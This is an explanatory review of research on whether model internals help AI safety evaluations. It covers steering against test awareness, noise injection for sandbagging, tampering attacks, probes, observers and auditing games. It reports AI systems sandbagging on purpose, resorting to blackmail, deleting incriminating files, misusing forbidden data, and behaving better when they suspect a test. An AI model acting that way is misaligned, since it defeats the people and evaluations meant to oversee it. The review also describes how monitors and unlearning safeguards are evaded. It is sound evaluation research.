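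A direction can also represent something real but have little to do with the behaviour an evaluator worries about. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* reports an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B in which a direction for test awareness distinguished prompts framed as tests from prompts framed as real use with an AUROC of about 0.81. The direction did not identify the answers on which the model deliberately underperformed.

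### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-known use of steering in a safety test appears in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report released with the model. It describes what was, to Anthropic's knowledge, the first audit of a leading model's internals before release. Sonnet 4.5 had done very well in tests for misaligned behaviour, but it often wrote that the situation looked like a test, and models rarely misbehave after writing that. The researchers wanted to know how it would behave if they suppressed this awareness, including any it did not put into words.

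They first looked for directions that might represent it. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the final one. Several features related to fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity on the misalignment tests had increased most. They chose four features from this comparison that responded to suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety. They found six more by other means, including one for living in a simulation or a dream.

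The last four directions came from pairs of prompts. One was the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario". Another contrasted an AI in a simulated test conversation with an AI in an ordinary conversation.

The researchers suppressed each of the 14 directions by steering against it at every token. They adjusted the strength by hand to change behaviour clearly without garbling the text, and left out transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled.

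The main test used 100 invented scenarios in which the model could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The table compares this test with two others.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed | Misaligned actions by the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
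| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

On the 100 scenarios, suppressing any of the 14 directions made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often, but misconduct appeared with only some of them. The misconduct rate was 0–5% for most directions, and the highest was 8–9%. Summaries that report a rise from 0% to 8% therefore describe only the most effective directions. Eight cases in 100 are compatible with an underlying rate of about 4% to 15%, and choosing the highest of 14 results tends to exaggerate the effect.

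In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presents the experiment as a success for subtracting the difference between a single pair of prompts. This is a simplification, because Anthropic tried four pairs and ten autoencoder features, with quite different results.

As a control, the researchers steered with ten random autoencoder features at the same strength as the chosen ones. These reduced mentions of testing less than the chosen features did, and none produced a misaligned action. So not every disturbance of that size makes Sonnet 4.5 misbehave. However, this control matches only the ten autoencoder directions. The directions from prompt pairs varied in length, and Anthropic reports no control made from unrelated pairs of prompts.

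The researchers also suppressed the directions during 50 longer audits, in which another model played the user and set up the situation. Suppressing two of the directions increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were well outside the range that random features produced. In one audit, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to train a model on user data marked "do not use". When the researchers suppressed the feature for suspicious content, it used the data while writing that this violated the policy. Even with the directions suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1.

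Suppressing some of the directions had a larger effect on an early version of Sonnet 4.5, which then misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4 on the invented scenarios. Anthropic concludes that later training made the model better behaved in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

### What the 8% means

The experiment is good evidence that Sonnet 4.5's perfect score depended partly on something these directions represent, but weaker evidence that this was awareness of being tested. A direction might combine test awareness with ethical caution, in which case subtracting it would remove both. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct, but can't rule it out.

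Steering may also have made the model less able to reason. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a test-awareness direction, it deleted the files without writing any reasoning about whether it should. Models that misbehave without steering usually do write such reasoning. Anthropic suggests that the model may simply have taken every action the scenario offered, or that steering had impaired its reasoning.

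Anthropic analysed 1,000 responses from the early version to see whether the features matter without steering. Among the responses that did not mention a test, the activity of the four features from the first comparison predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. These features seem to explain only a small part of why the model misbehaves in some runs and not others.

These results don't show how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to tempt it and few real conversations resemble them. The steered model may also have kept some awareness of the test, so the rate without that awareness could be higher than 8% even in these scenarios. The kind of misbehaviour is more informative than the rate. Sonnet 4.5 mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading situations, and did not pursue harmful aims of its own. Anthropic found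 no sign of a strategy to fool evaluators and suspects that recognising a test just makes the model's ethical principles more prominent.

### Repeating the experiment on other models

Researchers at UK AISI tried Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, a model with public weights, in a scenario that tests whether a model will resort to blackmail. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, Smith's AI-generated news summary of their post, reports that directions unrelated to testing changed the blackmail rate as much as the test-awareness directions did. One of the unrelated directions came from two sentences about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf. GLM-5 usually resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf. When steered towards the top shelf, it never did, and it often remarked that the situation was a test.

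Anthropic did not report this kind of control for Sonnet 4.5's prompt pairs. The AISI researchers still think Anthropic's experiments are probably detecting real adjustments to tests, but they want more work done before anyone relies on those experiments. Until someone explains why a direction about bookshelves affects blackmail, a change in behaviour after steering can't by itself show that the direction's label is correct.

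A direction's label can also miss part of what the direction represents. A commenter on *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* guesses that the Qwen model associates the word "human" with honest and cooperative behaviour. If so, subtracting a direction labelled "human evaluation" would also reduce that behaviour.

Researchers can get around the problem by using a model whose behaviour outside tests they already know. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model that researchers trained to write Python code with type hints (notes about the kind of data a program expects) during tests but not in deployment. Steering against test awareness made the model act as if it were deployed, even during tests. The method can therefore work, at least for a habit that researchers have deliberately tied to test awareness.

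A prompt can sometimes change what a model represents about its situation more effectively than steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model trained to write a special marker more often when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Adding a line to the system prompt that denied this was an evaluation brought the marker close to zero on every dataset, and steering had less effect. An evaluator with only query access could add that line. It may not work as well on models without such training, though, since OpenAI found that telling its models they were in a test made no significant difference.

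Results for other models are mixed. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering three open models towards test awareness made them carry out more harmful tasks when the tasks were hypothetical. On tasks with real data, the direction of the effect varied between models. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing test awareness left a Llama-based model's self-preservation score almost unchanged, while increasing awareness lowered it from 56.7% to 39.9%. The unsteered model used words that indicate awareness only 0.8% of the time, so there may have been little to suppress. Anthropic reports that the internals of the later Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

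### Adding noise to expose sandbagging

Steering requires a direction, and an evaluator may not know which one to use. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, that doesn't need one. The evaluator adds a small random number to each of the model's weights and repeats the evaluation. Noise should lower the score of a model that isn't sandbagging. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt the underperformance before it damages the underlying ability, and so raise the score.

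If $b$ is the score without noise and $m$ is the best score with it, the improvement ratio is:

$$\phi = \frac{m}{b}$$

Tice and colleagues tried five random sets of noise at about 100 strengths each and kept the highest ratio of a model's score with noise to its score without it. Some models were told to answer wrongly, while others were trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Average ratios for these sandbagging models ranged from 1.18 to 10.3, compared with 1.00 to 1.14 for the same models when they were not sandbagging. A simple classifier using only this ratio was right 96% of the time on models outside its training data. The very high ratios partly reflect low starting scores, since a model that goes from 9% to 90% has a ratio of 10.

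In the most realistic case, Mistral Large was instructed to do its best but read in a note that it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. It then scored 66.6% on 30 mathematics problems and sometimes wrote that it was answering wrongly on purpose. Two versions of the model with added noise got every problem right, and their reasoning did not mention the note's incentives.

The test did much worse against models that other researchers had built to resist detection. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, applied it to two versions of Llama-3.3-70B with hidden abilities. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant, but both figures fall within the range that Tice and colleagues found for honest models, so an evaluator relying on those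 earlier results would have concluded that neither model was sandbagging. The researchers also ran the test after they knew which models were sandbagging, so even this result may overstate how well the test works.

One likely reason is that these models were harder to disrupt. One of them had learned to imitate a weaker model's output probabilities, whereas a model that is only instructed to fail must keep following its instructions. When Taylor and colleagues tested models instructed to fail, noise roughly doubled the score. A small replication, *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, also used a prompt to induce sandbagging and found the effect with only some sets of noise.

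A large jump in the score is therefore good evidence of a hidden ability, because the noisy model has answered the questions correctly. If the score doesn't rise, we learn little about whether the model is honest. Noise may also harm performance on long, difficult tasks too much for a hidden ability to show, and Tice and colleagues had not tested the method on software engineering. A model might also notice the test, since *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations* reports that models can recognise random noise in their activations.

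More targeted methods may do better. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) changes groups of attention heads instead of adding noise everywhere. Taylor and colleagues recovered both models' full ability on a task by fine-tuning them on one correct example. However, the same training sometimes improved honest models, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it had occurred.

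### Predicting a model's worst behaviour

Changing a model's internals might also help evaluators estimate how it will respond to attacks nobody has tried yet. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for adversarial prompts, which are designed to get past a model's safeguards, but not for ordinary prompts.

Researchers used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with one method applied to each of 65 versions. They measured how much of this knowledge returned under five attacks that used prompts and six that changed the model's activations or weights. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack in 64 of the 65 versions.

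UK AISI supplied another prompt attack that most of the research team could not access. Fine-tuning matched or beat it in 60 versions. The correlations between the two types of attack were weaker with this prompt attack, and the clear ones came from changes to weights, not activations.

Che and colleagues also compared predictions of the worst result from prompts, using four predictors each time. When all four were results from other prompt attacks, the predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual outcome, explaining about 59% of the variation. When the four could include results from changing activations and weights, the correlation rose to 0.83, explaining about 69%. This comparison directly measures how much deeper access improves a prediction, and the gain was moderate.

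All the models came from one small Llama model, and larger ones may behave differently. In a second experiment, on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to succeed more often than prompts. Nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation.

Fine-tuning results can also greatly overstate what prompts will achieve. The best unlearning method lowered the model's score on a test of hazardous biology from 0.70 to 0.26, about the level of guessing. The best prompt attack raised it only to 0.28, while the best attack on internals or weights raised it to 0.66. The 0.66 figure is the relevant one if a model's weights are public or might be stolen. If people can reach the model only through a monitored service, that score shows that the knowledge is still in the weights, but not that any prompt can get it out.

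## How much internals improve predictions of behaviour

Che and colleagues measured how much deeper access improves predictions of a model's worst behaviour, but few other papers do this. Most report only how well a probe or other tool performs, so an evaluator can't use them to decide whether to ask for access.

### A fair test

A fair test names a behaviour, such as giving a wrong answer, and asks for a prediction before the model has acted. It uses inputs that played no part in building the predictor, and it compares the result with the best predictor that sees only text. With $S$ for the score on some measure, the value of access is the difference:

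$$\text{gain} = S_{\text{with internals}} - S_{\text{best text-only}}$$

In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. Of these questions, 400 are about obscure subjects, and the model gets 280 of those wrong, compared with 20 of the other 600. Using the model's activations, a probe correctly predicts whether the model is right or wrong on 870 questions. Always predicting a right answer would be correct on 700. Someone without access to the activations could predict a wrong answer for every obscure question and a right answer for the rest, and would be correct on 280 + 580 = 860. Access to the activations therefore raises accuracy by one percentage point over this rule, from 86% to 87%.

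An evaluator without access to a model's internals can read the prompt, question the model about its answer, keep a record of its past mistakes, or run an open model on the same text and use that model's activations. To show that internal access improves predictions, a probe of the target model has to beat the best of these text-only methods.

A prediction is also of little use if the evaluator can run the model and see what it does. Predictions are more useful for behaviour that is rare, that is expensive or dangerous to trigger, or that depends on a situation the evaluator can't recreate. Researchers mostly study behaviour that is easy to check, because they need to know the true outcome to score a prediction. Their results are therefore indirect evidence about the cases where predictions are most useful.

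### Whether an answer will be right

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, at the end of each question, before the model had written anything. They built a probe for each model by taking the difference between its average activations on trivia questions it went on to answer correctly and on those it got wrong. They then applied the probe to questions on other subjects without retraining it.

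They compared it with two methods that don't use the target's internals. One was a classifier trained on the same record of right and wrong answers, but its input was a text embedding of the question from a separate OpenAI model. In the other, they asked the target to state its confidence as a percentage. The table shows average AUROCs across the six models, using the better of these two methods for each model.

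| Test questions | Probe | Better method without internals | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.776 | 0.807 | −0.03 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.749 | 0.659 | +0.09 |
| Countries of cities | 0.842 | 0.695 | +0.15 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.665 | 0.629 | +0.04 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.834 | 0.612 | +0.22 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.557 | 0.579 | −0.02 |

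On familiar trivia, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. The probe did better on new factual subjects, and no method worked well on GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a signal about the model's competence that the question's text does not. The questions that some models answered with "I don't know" had especially low probe scores, so the signal may be something like confidence.

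The probe's gains on new subjects are partly due to a weak baseline. The text classifier was trained on trivia, and on arithmetic it scored below 0.5 for five of the six models. A capable language model reading the questions could at least tell an easy sum from a hard one. An evaluator could also check a few hundred answers in the new subject and retrain the text classifier on them. The probe's advantage is most useful when an evaluator doesn't know in advance which subjects will come up.

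In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether predicting a model's mistakes requires that model's own activations. They gave the same questions to several open models and trained probes to predict one model's mistakes from either its own activations or another model's. On three sets of factual questions, using a model's own activations changed the AUROC by between −0.014 and +0.021 compared with the best result from another model's. In mathematics, a model's own activations had no advantage.

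The reason seems to be that models tend to fail on the same questions. In the study, pairs of the three main models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. Signs that a question is hard for one model therefore help predict that another will get it wrong.

Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations usually gave better predictions than the other model's, by up to 0.034 when averaged over layers, but there was still no advantage in mathematics. The researchers see this as evidence of information that only the model itself has. However, the advantage may be smaller than it looks, because on these questions any sign that the other model knows the answer implies that the first model got it wrong, which puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage.

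For an evaluator of a closed model, this suggests that an open model of similar ability can provide most of the information needed to predict the closed model's factual mistakes. The evaluator would still have to query the closed model to record which questions it answers correctly. But each probe in this study was trained and tested on the same set of questions, so a model's own activations may still be more useful on new subjects, where Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found their gains.

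### Asking the model follow-up questions

In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) proposed a method that needs no internals beyond output scores. After the model answers a question, they ask it about 50 yes-or-no questions, such as whether its answer is correct or whether it can explain the answer. They record the probability of "yes" for each, add a few confidence scores, and train a linear classifier on these numbers to predict whether the original answer was right.

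The classifier can work even when the model's self-assessment is inaccurate. It can use a slight drop in how often the model answers "yes" to "Are you able to explain your answer?" after a mistake, even if "yes" remains the more likely reply. On programming contest problems, the method predicted GPT-4o-mini's success with an AUROC of 0.792, while simpler measures of confidence reached at most about 0.56.

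Sam and colleagues used open Llama models to compare the method with classifiers that use internals. On two sets of open-ended questions, the method did better than both a linear classifier trained on the last token's activations and one trained on all the model's logits. One likely reason is that it uses 50 numbers as inputs rather than several thousand, which leaves less room for overfitting. A probe with more training data or a better design might therefore have done better.

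The method needs the probability of "yes", which some services don't provide, but an evaluator can estimate it by asking the same question repeatedly. Sam and colleagues found that these estimates worked about as well as the actual probabilities. A more important limitation is that the method judges a response rather than forecasting it, because the questions come after the answer.

They also tested the classifier on models with a hidden system prompt that told them to introduce bugs into code. It distinguished these from normal models with 99% accuracy for GPT-3.5 and 100% for GPT-4o-mini. MacDiarmid and colleagues' probe for hidden sabotage was similarly accurate, but it required activations. A model that is merely told to sabotage code may be much easier to detect than one trained to do so. Still, because a classifier can be this accurate without activations, a probe's high accuracy alone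 is weak evidence that access to internals improves predictions.

### Checking for a known mechanism

Ordinary probes rely on correlations that may not hold on unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted a model's behaviour using only activations that earlier experiments had shown to cause its answers (*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*).

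In one of their tasks, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between a lower and an upper limit. To do this, it should compare the price with each limit, then combine the results. The researchers first use a form of activation patching to find the part of the activations that represents one of these steps.

They can then assess a new prompt $x$, perhaps one that gives prices in lira when the earlier prompts all used dollars. They save the identified part of the activations, $v(x)$, and copy it into runs on $k$ prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If $y$ is the model's answer to the new prompt, the score is the average probability of $y$ in those altered runs:

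$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} P\big(y \mid x_i,\; V \leftarrow v(x)\big)$$

If the model says "yes" to the lira prompt, and copying the identified part into ten of the dollar prompts gives "yes" an average probability of 0.9, the model probably used its normal method, so its answer is probably right. An average of 0.3 would suggest that the answer came from something else in the prompt.

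Huang and colleagues tested this on five tasks, including factual recall and multiple-choice questions. On familiar inputs, methods based on causal activations did about as well as the model's output probabilities, or slightly better. On unfamiliar inputs, the method above used an explanation of how the model works to predict its behaviour better than earlier methods did, improving the average AUROC by 13.84%.

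The result supports white-box access specifically, because the method changes activations as well as reading them. But the method was compared with output probabilities and ordinary probes, so its gain over a strong reader of the text is unknown. It can also score an answer only after the model has given it, and only if someone has already identified the mechanism involved. Researchers can't yet specify the steps for deciding whether to deceive a user, as they can for comparing prices.

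### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

*Would this change your answer?* comes closest to a fair test of the tools that describe activations. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 look for unexpected behaviour in open models' responses, mostly to real user prompts, and edit the prompts to find what caused it. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could return. The code used parameters named "max" and "min". When Opus renamed them "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the error.

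A predictor model then received the original transcript and a description of an edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers kept only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. Some predictors could also query Gemma's activations up to five times with one of three tools. The table shows the predictors' AUROCs on 1,294 such questions.

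| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result for Opus stayed the same with more queries and more tokens per query, and the tools didn't help with a smaller Qwen model either.

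The predictors did use the tools' output. Opus changed its answer on 8–16% of the questions, usually to say that the edit would have no effect. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did.

The main problem seems to be that the tools show what is present but not what caused what. The autoencoder's text identified the edited feature as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. In one transcript, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The user had not named a channel, and "xqc" appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Changing that default stopped the behaviour. But the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had picked a well-known name from memory.

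These tools had previously helped find secret words and hidden aims that researchers had trained into models. Such training tends to leave traces in the activations that don't correspond to anything in the prompt, so an unexpected word stands out. The cause of ordinary behaviour is often already in the prompt, where a predictor can read it.

This is strong evidence against requesting activations for this purpose with these tools. It is weaker evidence about probes trained for a specific behaviour, or about methods that change activations. The researchers excluded the latter because using them comes close to running the experiment. The behaviours all had a cause that someone could check by editing the prompt. It may be harder to infer from a transcript whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested affected its behaviour, so internals might add more there.

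The researchers also questioned how much the tools help people think of explanations. They described four odd behaviours to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 without revealing the causes. The natural language autoencoder had helped to explain all four, which included Opus answering English prompts in Russian. The models named the reported cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier, but the test suggests that a capable model could have proposed these explanations without seeing any activations.

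### Explanations that a model gives in words

A model's own explanations can be read without access to its internals, so if they help predict its behaviour, they raise the baseline for judging how much internals add. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had other models predict a target model's behaviour with and without the target's explanation of its decision. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the target. For the best targets, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

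The gains persisted with different predictors and when chains of thought replaced the explanations written for users. The weakest models gave less helpful explanations, but beyond a modest level of ability, helpfulness showed no clear trend with model size.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that a model's self-explanations show how it reached its decision. They may sound coherent because the model is pleasing the user or making things up, and the same model can give different answers and explanations on different runs. The paper also argues that current faithfulness tests aren't suited to self-explanations. These objections matter when an evaluator wants to know why a model acted, but an explanation can be wrong about the cause and still help someone predict the model's next action.

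Explanations can also mislead. *Would this change your answer?* describes an experiment that trained models to explain their own behaviour. Their explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. The gains Mayne and colleagues found may therefore not hold for every model or training method.

### Forecasting a response before it begins

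*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) forecasts a model's activations while it answers a prompt, using only its activations while it reads the prompt. The main target was the average activation over the whole answer at one layer of Qwen3.5-9B. The training data were 500,000 real user prompts with four sampled answers each, and the measure of success was $R^2$, the share of the variation between prompts that the forecast explains.

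The best forecasts reached an $R^2$ of 0.88 on similar prompts, 0.76 on prompts chosen to provoke odd behaviour, and 0.72 on a test of following instructions. These figures are less useful to an evaluator than they sound, because an average activation presumably reflects the answer's language, subject and format, which are often obvious from the prompt. A forecast could get all of these right and still miss the rare detail that makes an answer harmful.

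He and Jiralerspong therefore also checked whether the forecasts predicted behaviour. They trained probes on activations from real answers and applied them to the forecast activations, for four groups of behaviour that included deception and self-harm. In all four groups, this worked better than predicting the behaviour directly from the prompt's activations, though some gains were small. They didn't test a predictor that used only the prompt's text, so we don't know how much access to internals improved the predictions.

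Another experiment tested how much these forecasts depend on having the target's own activations as input. When an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, read the prompts, its activations predicted the average activation of Qwen3.5's answers with an $R^2$ of 0.806, compared with 0.856 for Qwen3.5's own activations. When the target was Gemma 4, which is from a different family, the figures were 0.819 and 0.846. An open model could therefore supply most of the input an outsider needs for these forecasts, but someone would still have to record the target's activations on many answers to train the forecaster.

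### A trained observer that shares the model's weights

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the clearest gain over a strong text reader. Researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to play an extra role, the observer, which answers questions about what the model does as an assistant. In one training task, the observer had to predict facts about a response before the assistant wrote it. In another, the assistant followed a hidden instruction, such as to speak like a pirate, and the observer had to answer questions about the resulting trait. Further training kept the assistant's behaviour close to the original.

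The observer uses the same weights as the assistant and can draw on everything the model computed during the conversation. The researchers tested it on five kinds of behaviour it had not been trained to detect, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and reward hacking.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 |
| Same model after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| More capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
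| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |

The observer's gain over the outside reader is about 0.08, measured from the probability each method gave to a fixed answer without reasoning first. When the methods could reason before stating a probability, the observer scored 0.823 and the outside reader 0.822. The researchers think the observer's score dropped mainly because models give coarse numbers when they state a probability.

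To test whether shared weights mattered, the researchers trained two larger models on the same data about Qwen. These models scored only 0.684 and 0.647. The outside reader did much better than either without this training, so the two models were weak baselines and the gap probably overstates the benefit of shared weights.

*Would this change your answer?* made a similar comparison and found no benefit. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how prompt edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as its own. These models were tested on the same kind of question they were trained on, while the observer in the other study had to handle new kinds. Shared weights might help a model handle new kinds of question, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

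The observer results cover one model with its written reasoning switched off, and the reward-hacking test had only 40 examples. The questions mostly concern completed transcripts, so they measure detection more than forecasting.

If the gain holds for larger models, a developer could train an observer and let outside evaluators question it through an ordinary interface, instead of giving them activations. The evaluators would need test cases with known answers to check that the developer had trained the observer properly. The training also improved the results of questioning the assistant directly, raising the AUROC from 0.776 to 0.892.

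### Whether the original computation matters

An evaluator investigating a past conversation may have the transcript and the model's weights but not the original activations. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, October 2026) tested how much would be lost if the model processed the conversation again in a slightly different form.

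The researchers gave four open models anecdotes from an online forum and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. The prompt also included a hint from the user about the answer. The researchers kept the cases where the model gave the hinted answer, and the monitor had to determine whether the hint had changed the model's answer. They knew whether it had because they had also run each anecdote without the hint.

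Each monitor was a small set of extra weights that switched on only after the model had answered. It could read the model's stored computations but not alter them. A program then appended the question "Would the answer have changed without the hint?", and the monitor answered yes or no.

Oldfield and colleagues trained separate monitors on the model's computations from the original run and from three alternatives, in which the model read a paraphrase, the same words packed into a single message, or the original conversation with a system prompt added before it. Every monitor had to predict what happened in the original run. The table shows their AUROCs beside those of two simpler methods.

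| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, without training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Gap between two output scores in the original run | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Monitor on a paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Monitor on the same words in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor with an added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
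| Monitor on the original computations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original computations gave the best average score for every model, but the gain over the best alternative was at most 0.014. For the smaller Gemma model, the gain could be due to chance.

All three alternatives used the target model's own weights, so the study didn't test how well a different model would do by reading the same text. An outsider without the weights couldn't have built any of these monitors, so the small gain is no argument against white-box access. It does suggest that evaluators with the weights lose little if nobody saved the activations. Even the "original" monitors used activations that the researchers had recomputed by running the exact text again, after checking on one model that this worked almost as well as using the live run.

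Exact wording matters more. Monitors given paraphrases scored 0.07–0.10 lower than monitors given the original computations. A developer that rewrites transcripts to protect users' privacy before sharing them could therefore make an evaluator's predictions noticeably worse.

The simplest method in the table may be the most useful for deciding what access to request, because it needs only two output scores per answer and no activations, and it came within 0.05 of the best monitor for every model. It subtracts the log-probability of the hinted answer from that of the alternative. A model that only narrowly prefers the hinted answer would probably have chosen the other one without the hint.

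The output-score method was less reliable on borderline cases. For roughly one test example in seven, paraphrasing the anecdote changed whether the hint had made a difference. The method's AUROC was as much as 0.275 lower on these examples than on the rest. Monitors with the original computations also did worse on them, but still had the highest average score for every model, often by a larger margin than before. The computations therefore help more than the average gain of about 0.01 suggests when the model's choice depends on small details.

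In a final experiment, the monitor saw Qwen3-14B answer without a hint and had to predict whether a given hint would have changed the answer. The original computations helped with this too, so their benefit doesn't depend on seeing the model respond to the hint.

These findings all depend on answers having only two options. In longer tasks, there may be no pair of output scores that captures the behaviour, and the relative value of activations could be quite different.

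### The gains side by side

The table below compares scores with and without the target model's internals, given as AUROCs unless marked otherwise. The two clearest gains are about 0.08 and 0.09. The 0.09 gain is over simple text-only methods, and the 0.08 gain comes mostly from judging finished transcripts, so neither shows that forecasts using internals beat a strong reader of the text.

| Behaviour | With the target's internals | Without them | Gain | Study |
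|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, familiar trivia | 0.776 | 0.807 | −0.03 | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues |
| Right answer, three new factual subjects | 0.752 | 0.661 | +0.09 | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues |
| Right answer, factual questions | Own activations | Another model's activations | −0.01 to +0.02 | Ashuach and colleagues |
| Right answer, unfamiliar prompts | 13.84% above output scores and ordinary probes | Not tested | Unknown | Huang and colleagues |
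| Effect of a prompt edit (Opus 4.8 predicting Gemma) | 0.812 with the best tool | 0.814 | −0.002 | *Would this change your answer?* |
| Average activation of a coming answer ($R^2$, Qwen3.5) | 0.856 | 0.806 with another model's activations as input | +0.05 | He and Jiralerspong |
| Misbehaviour, mostly in finished transcripts | 0.907 | 0.828 | +0.08 | *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* |
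| Whether a hint changed an answer | 0.96–0.98 | Not tested | Unknown | Oldfield and colleagues |

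## What internals have contributed to audits and incident investigations

Most studies that compare internals with text score one prediction at a time. In an audit, investigators have limited time to move between prompts, transcripts, training data and activations before reaching a verdict. Researchers test audits by training a flaw into a model and giving the model to people who don't know what the flaw is.

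### Finding a hidden aim

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models and to hide this aim. Four teams then investigated the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the hidden aim. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

The successful teams received the weights and the training data together, so this result, which people often cite as evidence for deeper access, doesn't show how much the internals alone contributed. Between them, the teams used sparse autoencoders, prompt-based attacks, and searches of the training data. These methods also overlap, since an autoencoder can help search the data by picking out documents that activate the same features as a suspicious answer.

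Anthropic later tested auditing agents on a model with the same hidden aim, which better separated the effect of internals from the effect of access to training data. Descriptions of activations helped agents that had no training data, but gave no further help to agents that could search only the pretraining documents. Internals therefore partly substituted for training data the agents didn't have.

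Marks and colleagues had their teams investigate only a model with a hidden objective, so the game couldn't measure how often the same methods would raise suspicion about a model without one.

### The sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, published by Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute in December 2025, describes a game in which a red team prepared five models, some of them honest, and a blue team tried to work out which ones were deliberately underperforming. To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of at least 90% to each sandbagging model and at most 50% to each honest one.

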